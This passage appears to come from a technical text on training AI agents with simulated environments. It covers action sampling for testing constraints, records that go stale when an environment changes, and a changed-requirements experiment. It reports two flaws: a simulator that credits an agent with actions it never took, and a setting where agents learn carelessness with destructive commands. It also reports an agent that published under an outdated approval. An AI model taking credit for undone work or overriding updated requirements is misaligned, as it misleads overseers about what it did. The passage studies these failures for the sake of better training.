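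Trials can also reveal constraints that experts never break, but only if they include actions that break them. Suppose the robot stands beside a glass with both hands full in 1,000 of the 20,000 states. If the team picks four actions per state at random from VirtualHome's 50,000 possible action-object pairs, it can expect 0.08 attempts to grab that glass across those 1,000 states. If it instead samples the four actions from the agent's own policy, and the policy proposes the grab one time in twenty, it can expect 200 attempts. Sampling from the policy therefore works well for exposing mistakes the agent tends to make, but it rarely tests constraints the agent is unlikely to break.

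### When the records no longer match

A simulator's rules can be wrong from the start. Cao and colleagues found that τ-bench's simulated customer sometimes confirms an action and ends the conversation in the same message. The agent then never carries out the action, yet some of these attempts count as successes by accident. Training on that score would reward an agent for work it didn't do. Actions can also have different consequences in a simulator than in the live system. Deleting a test database may do no harm, so an agent that practises there has no reason to be careful with a command that would be disastrous in the live system.

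Accurate records can also become false when the environment changes. If the shop starts to allow two exchanges per order, every record of a rejected second exchange becomes false. A team can check for such changes by repeating a random sample of its trials. If 5% of the records have become false, a sample of 60 will include at least one about 95% of the time.

When the agent changes, its exploration records remain true but may show mistakes it no longer makes. This can happen in Early Experience, which collects alternative actions only once, whereas ReTerm keeps adding new failures.

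Repeating old trials won't reveal that a rule has changed if the software doesn't enforce it, because the environment responds exactly as before. The agent has to check which rule currently applies. Shen tested this with tasks in which the owner changes the requirements partway through. In one, the owner revises the validation rule and replaces the approval after the agent has finished its work correctly and received approval. The agent trained on work alone published with the old approval, while the one trained with the penalty updated its report and obtained a new approval before publishing. On 32 new tasks, the penalty raised the share of attempts that finished without a violation from 53.1% to 89.1%, although neither agent had trained on changing requirements. When the approval message itself introduced the new requirements, the share reached only 62.5%, up from 27.1%.
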